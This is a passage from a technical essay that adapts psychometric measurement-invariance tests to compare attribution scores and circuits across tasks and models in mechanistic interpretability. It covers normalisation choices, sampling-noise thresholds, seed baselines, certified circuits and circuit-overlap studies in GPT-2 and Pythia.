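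This is common practice. *A Implies B* (2024), which studies logical reasoning, calibrates its logit differences with averages over prompts to keep scores between 0 and 1, and *For What Reason?* (2026) still uses a normalised logit difference. However, the denominator varies. Makelov and colleagues report the fraction by which a patch lowers the original logit difference. If the clean value is 3, the corrupted value is −3 and a patch lowers the output by 1.5, that fraction is 1.5/3, or 50%, but the share of the total effect is 1.5/6, or 25%.

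Dividing by the total effect doesn't correct for the curvature of probabilities, and it can make the distortion worse. If corruption lowers the logit difference by 6 on both the undecided prompt and the 95% prompt, the total effect in probability is about 0.50 on the first and 0.90 on the second. The head's share is then about 5% on the first and 0.5% on the second, so the division widens the gap from fivefold to nine- or tenfold. In logits, the head's share is 0.1/6 on both.

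A share is also unstable when the total effect is close to zero. If the whole corruption changes the logit difference by only 0.01, a head with an effect of 0.4 gets a share of 4,000%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that on several individual prompts, the IOI circuit recovers tens of thousands of percent of the full model's logit difference.

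### Averaging over prompts and tokens

With such outliers, averaging before dividing can give a very different result from dividing before averaging. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit reaches 3.0 and 0.4. The two percentages are 75% and 400%, which average 238%. Averaging the logit differences first gives 3.4/4.1, or 83%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages for the same circuit and got substantially higher figures. Averaging first is safer, although it gives more weight to prompts with a large logit difference.

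In the components-as-indicators design, where each prompt is a case, dividing each prompt's scores by its own total effect can also remove the variation that the factor is supposed to capture. Suppose three heads score 1, 0.6 and 0.4 on a prompt with a total effect of 4, and twice as much on a prompt with a total effect of 8. The second prompt appears to engage the mechanism twice as strongly, but after the division both prompts have identical scores. Dividing all the scores by one average total effect for the whole context preserves the difference.

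The average also depends on the mix of prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit recovered more of the logit difference when sentences named the two people in one order than in the other. Two contexts with different proportions of these templates would have different averages even if the model processed each template the same way in both contexts.

Scores need to be combined across tokens in a consistent way too. If a head has an effect of 0.6 at one token and none elsewhere, its average over tokens is 0.06 in a 10-token prompt and 0.02 in a 30-token prompt, but its sum is 0.6 in both. Averaging over tokens makes heads look less important in longer prompts, which matters if one task has longer sentences. Researchers can avoid this problem by summing, or by patching a head at all positions at once.

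### Which rescalings change the test

It may seem that dividing by the total effect would help scores pass the metric test. It doesn't if the analyst divides every method's scores in a context by the same number $k$:

$$\frac{x}{k} = \frac{\tau}{k} + \lambda\,\frac{\eta}{k} + \frac{\varepsilon}{k}$$

The division doesn't change the loading $\lambda$, only the unit of the factor, so the configural and metric tests give the same result with or without the division. In the example of the larger logits, if all the methods' scores grow by a factor of 1.5, the metric test can pass on both the raw scores and the shares. But the variance of importance is 2.25 times larger in the second model on the raw scores, and equal in the two models on the shares. The test can't determine which comparison is right, so the analyst has to decide whether the claim concerns effects in logits or shares of the total.

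The scalar test is more sensitive to this division, because $k$ also divides the intercepts. Suppose all loadings are 1, one method has an intercept of 0.2 in both contexts, and the others have intercepts of 0. Halving all the scores in the second context reduces that method's intercept there to 0.1, so the scores are no longer scalar invariant. The division is harmless if every method gives unimportant components a score of zero. It can also remove a difference in intercepts, for instance if larger logits had inflated the intercept in one context.

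Dividing the scores from only some of the methods changes the metric test, but sometimes the analyst should do it. If one model has larger final logits, this scales up its patching and gradient scores but may not affect a score computed only from a head's own weights. The loadings then differ between the models until the analyst rescales the scores that depend on the output.

Standardising each method separately within each context is much riskier. This means subtracting the method's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every column of scores has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the factor's variance is 1 in both contexts and a method without error has a loading of 1 for grammar and 2 for geography. Its standard deviations are also 1 and 2, so standardising makes both loadings 1 and removes the difference that the metric test should have found. It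 also sets all the averages, which the scalar test needs, to 0. Standardising can also create a difference in loadings. If the loading is 1 in both contexts but the error variance is 0 in one and 3 in the other, the standard deviations are 1 and 2, and the loadings become 1 and 0.5.

An analyst can instead put methods with very different units on a similar scale by dividing each method's scores by one standard deviation, computed from both contexts together. This changes the method's loading and intercept by the same proportion in both contexts, so it can't affect whether invariance holds.

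Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so that scores run from 0 to 1. Done separately in each context, it has the same faults as standardising, and it also depends entirely on the two most extreme components. For example, a score of 0.4 becomes 1 in a context where the scores are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, but 0.1 in a context that also has a head at 4.0. Subtracting the lowest score also changes the ratios between scores within a single context. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* that multiplying all attributions by a constant preserves their ratios but adding a constant doesn't. Scores of 1, 2 and 4 become 0, 1/3 and 1, so the largest is three times the middle one instead of twice. As with standardising, a shared minimum and range for each method would leave the invariance test unaffected, though a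 score of 0 would no longer mean no effect.

Taking absolute values is safe only if all the scores have the same sign. Otherwise, a head that adds 0.4 and a head that subtracts 0.4 get the same score, which turns a straight line through zero into a V. A context with more negative heads will have more cases on the folded side, and this alone can make the loadings differ. Absolute values also inflate the scores of unimportant heads when the data are noisy. It is better to keep the signs for the test and drop them only when reporting the size of an effect.

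### What completeness settles

A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the output:

$$\sum_i S_i = m(x) - m(x')$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, prove this for integrated gradients applied to a network's inputs. They consider completeness desirable when people use the scores as amounts, for instance to explain an insurance premium. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* holds that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Completeness does tie the scores to the output's units, and dividing complete scores by the total effect gives shares that sum to 1.

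Scores can satisfy completeness equally well for a log-probability, a probability or a logit difference, so completeness doesn't determine which output to use. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives the log-probability of a class as an example of an output.

Completeness also does not determine how to divide the total. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns all of this increase to the first input, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, assigns half to each. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one over the other somewhat subjective. Likewise, scores could be complete in two contexts even if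 the same role receives 1 in one and 0.5 in the other.

The proof is also limited to inputs, which don't feed into one another as components can. If one head passes a signal worth 2 logits to a second head, which passes it to the output, both heads can score 2, and the scores sum to 4 when the total effect is 2. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless states that the integrated version of edge attribution patching satisfies completeness.

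Approximating the integral with a few points introduces another error. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a function that equals its input between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. For an input of 2, the exact integral gives the correct total of 1. The slopes at five evenly spaced points, ending at the input itself, are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their average times 2 is 0.8.

Activation patching isn't complete either. *Towards Best Practices* reports that patching several neighbouring MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL had a peak effect 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects.

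Even when scores are complete, researchers may change them afterwards. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) predicted where people look in a picture as they listen to a sentence. Their raw scores sum to the model's measure of how well the text and image match. They set negative scores to zero because earlier work had found them unreliable, then rescaled the rest to sum to one. This is reasonable for predicting gaze, but the results are no longer shares of the model's output. For example, scores of 3, 1 and −2 sum to 2, so their shares of the total are 1.5, 0.5 and −1. The rescaled scores would be 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

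### Why 87% and 89% are not comparable

An early result on GPT-2 small shows how a percentage can be reported without its unit. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI for the full model. Knocking out everything outside the circuit lowered it by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tests the model on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. The metric is the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones, and ranges from −1 to 1. The full model scored 0.817 and the circuit 0.727. The paper reports the circuit's score as 89.5% of the full model's, although dividing the rounded scores gives 89.0%.

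The 87% is a share of a logit difference and the 89% is a share of a probability difference, so the Greater-Than circuit's slightly higher score may not mean it is better. A rough conversion to the same units treats each average as if it came from a single prompt and ignores all words other than the answers compared.

| Circuit | Recovery in log-odds | Recovery in probability difference |
|---|---|---|
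| IOI | 3.10 of 3.56 (87%) | 0.914 of 0.945 (97%) |
| Greater-Than | 1.84 of 2.30 (80%) | 0.727 of 0.817 (89%) |

With both scores in the same unit, the IOI circuit recovers seven or eight percentage points more, whichever unit is used. The conversion is too crude to establish that the IOI circuit is better, but it shows that the order of the published percentages depends on the mismatch in units.

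The zero points are also a choice. Neither paper subtracts the output of a fully corrupted model, so 0% means that the two names, or the valid and invalid years, are equally likely. A model can score below 0%. Hanna, Liu and Variengien measured a probability difference of −0.366 when they corrupted the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. Using that value as the zero point would raise the Greater-Than figure to 92%. The two papers also used different ablations, so a fair comparison would require running both circuits again with the same metric, zero point and ablation.

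## Measuring sampling noise and setting a threshold for failure

Attribution scores vary even when the task and the model stay the same. Two samples of grammar prompts give the same head different average scores, so a test that counted every difference as a failure would fail two samples from the same task. The analyst needs to know how much scores vary between samples from one context before deciding that two contexts differ.

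### How much one task differs from itself

Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama models are newer than GPT-2 small and about ten times as large. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. Patching every edge exactly takes a lot of compute, so they did it only for GPT-2 small, on IOI and Greater-Than. The standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often close to half its mean. With edge attribution patching, which approximates these scores using gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

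Averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean, or 10% if the two are equal. But selecting a circuit magnifies the remaining noise, because a small change in score can move an edge across the cut-off. An edge with a true average of 0.102 and a standard error of 0.005 will fall below a cut-off of 0.1 in about a third of samples.

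To measure how much whole circuits change, Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap resamples, which are datasets drawn with replacement from the original prompts, and ran circuit discovery on each. They measured the overlap of two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap between bootstrap circuits was 0.561, about the same as for two 25-edge circuits that share 18 of their 32 distinct edges. The average was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts.

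Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise. But a new dataset should vary about as much as a bootstrap resample of the same size, so the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 could also come from differences between the datasets, such as their size. The averages also cover different tasks, because the paraphrase experiment left out subject–verb agreement. Across the five model–task combinations that all three experiments share, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

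The bootstrap figures also vary widely between models and tasks:

| Model | Greater-Than | IOI | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

Suppose a researcher finds that the circuits for two tasks overlap by 0.56. If resampled circuits for the same task overlap with one another by about as much, the 0.56 is not evidence of a difference between the tasks. If they overlap by 0.9, it suggests a real difference. The configural test addresses whether a high overlap between tasks is evidence of a shared mechanism.

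Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit must have an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples to be called stable. Only one entry in the table meets this minimum, and that circuit has a single edge.

Other models can be much less noisy. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) ran three discovery methods on 16 cases from *InterpBench*, a set of small synthetic transformers with known circuits. It ran each method three times per case, with new seeds and prompt samples. In 11 cases, each method's error count was the same in all three runs. No single figure for sampling noise will suit every comparison, so the analyst has to measure it for the models and tasks being compared.

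### How psychometricians compare nested models

Psychometricians judge invariance by how much worse a model fits after they add a constraint. The metric model is nested in the configural model, and the scalar model is nested in the metric model, so neither can fit better than the one before it. Psychometricians reject a constraint if the model fits so much worse that the constraint is probably false.

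The chi-square statistic measures the gap between the data's averages, variances and covariances and those the model implies, and it grows with the number of cases. If the loadings are equal across contexts, constraining them to be equal should raise chi-square by about the number of degrees of freedom gained. With four indicators and two contexts, the metric model gains three degrees of freedom, and a rise above 7.8 would occur by chance only 5% of the time.

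Leitgöb and colleagues report that this test is often too restrictive and sensitive to sample size. With enough cases, it rejects constraints that are wrong by a trivial amount. Most researchers therefore also use two indices that depend less on sample size. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom and per case, and 0 is the best value. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model's misfit with that of a baseline model in which the indicators are unrelated, and 1 is the best value:

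$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{g\,(\chi^2 - df)}{df \cdot N}}, \qquad \text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}$$

Here $g$ is the number of contexts, $N$ the total number of cases, and the subscript 0 marks the baseline model. If chi-square is smaller than its degrees of freedom, the difference counts as zero. In an invented example, two models have 144 heads each, and the baseline model has a chi-square of 662 on 12 degrees of freedom:

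| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 6 | 4 | 0.997 | 0.059 |
| Metric | 20 | 7 | 0.980 | 0.114 |

By the usual cutoffs, a constraint fails if CFI falls by more than 0.01 or RMSEA rises by more than 0.015. Here CFI falls by 0.017, RMSEA rises by 0.055 and chi-square rises by 14, so metric invariance fails on every criterion.

The criteria sometimes give conflicting results. Perazzo, Granville‐Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, compared responses from Brazil and the United Kingdom to a questionnaire for five-year-olds about their teeth. When they made the loadings equal across the two countries, CFI fell by only 0.004, but RMSEA rose by 0.018. They treated this as a failure and let the loading differ for one item, about not smiling because of how one's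 teeth look.

### Why the usual cutoffs don't carry over

These cutoffs come from simulations of questionnaire-like data, and even psychometricians dispute them. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found that a CFI cutoff of 0.002, five times stricter than 0.01, worked well in their simulations. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* notes that only a few simulation studies have reported cutoffs and none examined more than two groups. According to *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences*, the common cutoffs do not generalise well.

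Attribution scores resemble the simulated data less than most questionnaire responses do. Survey respondents are roughly independent, but components used as cases are not, because heads pass signals to one another and heads in the same layer read the same residual stream. If scores within a layer correlate at 0.2 and each layer has 12 heads, the variance of an average is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2 times what it would be for independent heads, so 144 heads carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. A chi-square test that treats all 144 as independent will reject true constraints too often.

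The scores are also heavy-tailed, with a few components scoring very high and most scoring near zero. Méloux and colleagues built 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small with different settings, and only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The standard chi-square test assumes roughly normal data, where no single case matters much. But if one head scores 3.0 and the other 143 score 0.1 or −0.1, that head accounts for 86% of the sum of squares. A small change in its score under one method can noticeably change that method's loading. Corrected versions of chi-square allow for heavy tails, but they generally still assume independent cases.

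Finally, the architecture fixes the number of components. A survey researcher can recruit more people for more precision, but GPT-2 small will always have 144 heads. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* gives the usual cutoffs for samples of more than 300, and two models of this size have 288 heads between them. Using edges as cases causes the opposite problem. A constraint that adds a misfit of only 0.0005 per case raises chi-square by about 0.1 with 288 heads but by 32 with the edges of two such models. Whether the test passes would then depend largely on the architecture.

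The standard test estimates how much the results would vary if one drew new cases from a population. Here the cases are attention heads, and GPT-2 small has no more of them to draw. The analyst sampled the prompts, so the sampling noise comes from them.

### A threshold from resampled prompts

In psychometrics, *Permutation Randomization Methods for Testing Measurement Equivalence and Detecting Differential Item Functioning*, by Jorgensen, Kite and colleagues, replaces fixed cutoffs with a permutation test, which estimates from the data how large a difference chance would produce. *Applying Permutation Tests and Multivariate Modification Indices to Configurally Invariant Models* illustrates the test with students from two schools. The researcher repeatedly reassigns the students to the schools at random, refits the model and records its misfit. The observed misfit counts as evidence of a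 difference between the schools only if it is unusually large compared with these values. This works even when the factor model is only approximately right, because the approximation affects the shuffled data too.

For attribution scores, the equivalent is to shuffle prompts, since shuffling heads would treat them as independent. Mixing the prompts of two tasks would produce a blend of both, so it is better to split the prompts of one task. This gives a resampling null, the disagreement that appears when both samples come from the same context. The procedure for methods as indicators is:

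1. Fix the attribution methods, the output metric and the number of prompts per context, say 500.
2. Take 1,000 prompts from one context and split them at random into two halves of 500.
3. Average each component's scores over each half, under every method, and treat the halves as two contexts.
4. Fit the configural, metric and scalar models, and record how much the misfit grows at each step.
5. Repeat the split and the fits 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the threshold for that step.
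6. Do the same for the other context, and use the larger of the two thresholds.
7. Run the test between the two contexts with 500 prompts from each. A step fails if its misfit grows by more than the threshold.

Suppose making the loadings equal between grammar and geography raises chi-square by 14. This exceeds the textbook limit of 7.8, so metric invariance fails by that standard. But if the 95th percentile of the rise is 21 for splits of the grammar prompts and 26 for splits of the geography prompts, a rise of 14 is within the range that sampling noise produces. The threshold from the splits can also be lower than the textbook limit. The same procedure works for CFI and RMSEA. It also works with prompts as cases and components as indicators, where each half supplies the rows of one context.

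The halves must be as large as the samples in the real comparison. If that comparison uses 500 prompts per context, halves of 250 would double the variance of the averages and make the threshold too lenient. An analyst with only 500 prompts can instead draw pairs of bootstrap resamples of 500, or run the real comparison with 250 per context. The splits should also preserve the structure of the sample. If a claim is meant to hold for new templates and not just new names, all prompts from the same template should go into the same half.

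The analyst can score each prompt once under each method, store the results and average them differently for every split. Only the factor models need refitting, so the extra computation is modest.

A pass means little if the threshold is high. With 20 prompts per context, the scores may be so noisy that almost any two tasks would pass, so researchers should report the threshold with the result. With very many prompts, the threshold becomes so low that tiny differences cause a failure, and researchers then have to judge whether the difference in loadings is large enough to matter. The threshold also accounts only for noise from prompts, so two or three heads that behave oddly under one method can still cause a failure. The test is therefore worth repeating with each layer left out in turn.

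### Retrained models as the baseline

Splitting prompts is enough for a claim about two particular sets of weights, but a claim about model families needs a baseline from retrained copies of the same model, because training with another random seed can produce different heads. If two retrained copies differ as much as two families do, we can't attribute the difference between the families to the families themselves.

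He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, show how large this variation can be. They examined ten training runs, differing only in their seed, of Pythia-160m, a language model with 144 heads. They replaced the outputs of selected heads with the same heads' outputs on a donor prompt with a different answer, and counted the set of heads as sufficient if the model then preferred the donor's answer on more than 90% of prompts.

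All ten runs were 91% to 99% accurate on IOI. One head was enough in two runs, four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set found had five heads. A single head could carry the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run, but the best head in another could do so on only 23.6%. A change of seed can produce the difference between a one-head and a three-head mechanism, which a researcher comparing two models might attribute to architecture or training data.

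The choice of checkpoint also matters. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

For the seed baseline, the analyst runs the invariance test on every pair of retrained models within a family and compares the results with those for pairs from different families. Ten seeds give 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each seed appears in nine of them. A single unusual run therefore affects a fifth of the pairs and could set the 95th percentile by itself, so ten seeds give only a rough threshold. Developers release most large models with one seed, so it is safer to limit claims about these models to the released weights.

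### Certified circuits and sequential tests

Recent work controls error more strictly for circuits and single effects. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the instability of circuit selection. It deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, runs any circuit discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if it appears in a large enough share of the runs. If the runs don't consistently include or exclude a component, the method abstains and leaves it out.

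The result comes with a guarantee, at 99.9% confidence, that the decisions it did make would stay the same after any $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

where $\tau$ is the required share of runs and $p_{\text{del}}$ the probability of deletion. At the default settings for image models, 0.95 and 0.6, the guarantee covers one change. Raising the deletion probability to 0.99 extends it to 59 changes, but each run then sees only about 1% of the examples. On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits for IOI and Greater-Than matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 58% and 75% fewer edges. With stored results, the whole procedure took about 2.4 times as long as running the discovery algorithm once.

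This is useful for comparing circuits, because a component shouldn't count as a difference between two tasks if the method abstains on it in either one. But a new sample of 500 prompts may change all 500, far more than the guarantee covers, so the resampling null is still necessary.

Researchers also often check their results as they go and stop when the answer looks clear. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for this, since each check is another chance to stop on a misleading result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 102 prompts were enough to establish that a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the clean behaviour on average, and 357 were enough for 95%. After 2,000 prompts, the estimates were 96.4% for a three-head circuit and 95.9% for a seven-head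 circuit, each with a margin of about half a percentage point. The intervals overlap, so these figures alone don't establish which circuit is better. Asiaee recommends testing both circuits on the same prompts and analysing the paired differences, which usually vary less.

He and colleagues apply sequential tests to claims such as "at most two heads suffice". The usual practice is to estimate success rates on a batch of prompts and judge the claim from the estimates. In six GPT-2 models, this practice accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their sequential test accepted none in 3,600 attempts. The test needs more interventions when the success rate is closer to the threshold, roughly four times as many when the gap is halved. Establishing a circuit's size can therefore take many interventions even when the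 model's accuracy is high.

These sequential methods control the error in averages and success rates. They can help a researcher decide how many prompts to collect before the invariance test, but even very precise estimates of a head's average score in two tasks do not show whether the loadings are equal.

Testing components one at a time requires a further correction. At the 5% level, testing all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would produce about 1,600 false alarms if no edge differed between the tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to its circuit comparisons, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. However, its guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026), a study of connections between neurons, uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli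 version, which is valid under any dependence. For 32,491 edges, its cutoffs are about 11 times stricter, so it will miss more real differences.

### When the baseline model is wrong

The resampling null can't detect a factor model that is wrong in the same way in both halves. If two factors drive the scores and the analyst assumes one, the loadings may agree perfectly between halves and between tasks. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, complains that psychometricians overlook this problem because lenient fit indices let them accept bad configural models. In that case, Hayduk writes, testing for invariance only shows whether the groups' models misrepresent the world in the same way.

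Hayduk's main example is a model of 12 survey questions about work in Britain and the United States. It had a chi-square of 399.6 on 102 degrees of freedom, about 20 standard deviations above the value expected of a correct model. The researchers who built it accepted the fit as adequate, then paid attention to rises in chi-square of 10 to 20 when they added equality constraints.

*Anger and Anxiety as Sequential Predictors of Fatigue* reports a configural model of anger with an RMSEA of 0.206, when values below 0.08 usually count as acceptable. Constraining the loadings to be equal lowered CFI by only 0.001, from 0.854 to 0.853. That drop is well within the usual cutoff, but the model fits badly with or without the constraint.

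Hayduk recommends taking the chi-square test of the configural model seriously. That is reasonable for surveys with independent respondents, but the ordinary test isn't reliable for dependent, heavy-tailed scores. An analyst of attribution scores can instead check which covariances the model fails to reproduce in each half of the prompts. Errors that appear in only one half are probably sampling noise, while large errors that appear in both suggest that the model is wrong. Small errors can recur by coincidence, because with 144 heads even unrelated errors typically correlate by about 0.08 in either direction, and because both halves contain the same heads.

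Hayduk also tested the work model by adding the respondents' sex and age. If the three assumed factors were right, sex and age should have affected the answers only through those factors, but the model couldn't account for many of the correlations between these two variables and individual questions. An analyst could test a model of attribution scores in the same way by adding each head's layer. If gradient scores are systematically lower in early layers than the other methods' scores would predict, importance isn't the only link between depth and the scores, and the analyst should revise the model before comparing any loadings.

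## Configural test: do the same indicators measure the same thing?

The configural test comes first because equal loadings mean little if the indicators reflect different things in the two contexts. This test allows the loadings to differ in size. If the indicators are methods, the analyst checks whether a single factor explains how much the methods agree. If they are components, the analyst checks whether the same heads and MLP blocks take part in the behaviour. Most of the published evidence concerns components.

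### Whether the methods share one factor

Suppose four methods score every head: activation patching, a gradient method, a score computed from the weights, and direct logit attribution. The analyst fits the one-factor model to each task separately. On the grammar task, the standardised loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If errors are unrelated, the correlation between two methods is the product of their loadings. Patching and the gradient method then correlate at 0.56, and the other two methods at 0.30. The product of these two correlations is 0.168. The other two ways of pairing the four methods give the same product, as they must under a one-factor model.

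On the geography task, these two correlations are still 0.56 and 0.30, but the other four are 0.1. The products are now 0.168, 0.01 and 0.01, so one factor doesn't fit. Patching and the gradient method seem to measure one thing, and the weight score and direct logit attribution another. This may be because more of the important heads on this task work through later heads, and direct logit attribution misses these indirect effects.

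The same split on both tasks would be less serious, because configural invariance allows more than one factor if the pattern is the same in every context. But a model with two factors and two methods per factor has only one degree of freedom per context, so the analyst would need more methods to test it properly.

Even when the model fits, the analyst should check the loadings. A method might have a loading of 0.7 on one task and almost zero on the other. One factor could still fit both tasks, but the method barely reflects that factor on the second task. It is best to drop such a method from both tasks before looking at which task has the higher scores.

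A failed test can also reveal that the tasks differ in how many backup components they have. As Heimersheim and Nanda's example showed, corrupting a component can give a very different score from restoring it if the component has a backup. If geography has many backups and grammar has few, the two kinds of patching will give similar scores on grammar and different scores on geography. Both methods work correctly, but a geography component can be sufficient without being necessary, so the researcher has to choose whether "importance" means sufficiency or necessity.

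### How much methods disagree

Li and Subramani compared the integrated version of edge attribution patching with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that divides the output among the parts of each layer in turn. The two methods' component scores for the same prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.36. If both methods reflect importance equally well and share no errors, each has a standardised loading of about 0.6, and importance explains about 36% of the variation in each method's scores.

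The circuits differ even more. Two circuits for the same task, one from each method, had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while two circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 when both came from edge attribution patching. The choice of method matters more than the choice of task, which is the reverse of what the multitrait-multimethod matrix should show. If a researcher used one method for grammar and the other for geography, the differences between the circuits would mostly reflect the methods.

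Some methods barely agree. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses leave-one-out as its reference method, removing one input word at a time and recording the change in the output. The tests used BERT, an older transformer, to judge whether film reviews are positive. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, correlated with leave-one-out at 0.22 on single sentences and 0.25 on longer reviews. Integrated gradients correlated at −0.05 and 0.00. These scores are for input words rather than heads, but the methods have close counterparts for components.

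Under a one-factor model with unrelated errors, a correlation of zero means that at least one of the two methods doesn't reflect the factor. With only two methods, we can't tell which one. It could be leave-one-out, which underrates a word if another word can make up for its absence. This is another reason to use at least four methods.

A second version of relevance propagation, CP-LRP, passes no relevance back through the attention weights. It correlated with leave-one-out at 0.52 on the sentences but 0.26 on the longer reviews. Both correlations are positive, so this difference isn't a configural failure. It could come from smaller loadings or larger errors, which the metric test has to separate.

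Relevance propagation can also give different scores for two models that compute the same function, which makes it harder to compare models. You et al. use the example of the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. At each multiplication, the method splits the relevance equally between the two factors. If the model computes (2 × 3) × 4, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 either way, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

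The same thing happened in two small attention networks that differed only in the order of their multiplications. Their AttnLRP scores correlated at 0.79, although the networks always gave the same outputs. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but those scores correlated with leave-one-out at −0.37. A method can therefore be consistent across models and still not measure what the other methods measure.

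### Whether the same components take part

When the indicators are components, the analyst puts the same candidate heads into the factor model in both contexts and checks that the same ones have clear loadings. Most published studies just extract a circuit from each context and measure the overlap, which is a useful first check but doesn't test loadings. A head that scores 0.5 on every prompt belongs in both circuits, but its loading is zero because its score never varies.

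Low overlap is also weak evidence of different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this by keeping the task the same and changing the tokens. Five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. If a prompt contains A B C D, then unrelated tokens, then A B C again, the right answer is D. Four conditions each used tokens from one frequency band, ranging from rare to very common, and a fifth mixed the bands. Three new sets of prompts per condition and model gave 75 circuits.

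The circuits came from ACDC, a search algorithm that removes each edge in turn and leaves it out if the model's output barely changes. The table shows how much the circuits overlapped and how accurately each one copied when the researchers used corrupted activations for all edges outside it.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
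|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4b, a circuit extracted for rare tokens and one extracted for common tokens overlap by about 0.37, but two circuits for the same frequency band overlap by only 0.385. Without the second figure, a researcher might take the first as evidence of two mechanisms. The gap between the two kinds of overlap is statistically distinguishable from zero in every model, so frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects, but the effect is small compared with the variation between sets of prompts.

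This seems to be partly because the models have several interchangeable routes to the answer, and ACDC keeps some of them almost arbitrarily. The edges common to all five conditions preserved 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four of the conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

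*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports a transfer efficiency of 81% to 97%. The researchers started with the edges common to all conditions, added edges they call band-specific, and compared the gain on other bands with the gain on the circuit's own band. In Pythia-1.4b, the gain was 73.3 points on other bands and 75.6 on the circuit's own band, a ratio of 97%. However, these gains equal the whole difference between the common edges and the full circuit, while edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The added sets therefore seem to include edges that several bands share. This makes the transfer efficiency good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but weaker evidence about the edges specific to one band.

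In a separate experiment that didn't rely on the circuits, the researchers took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same band changed this rate by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

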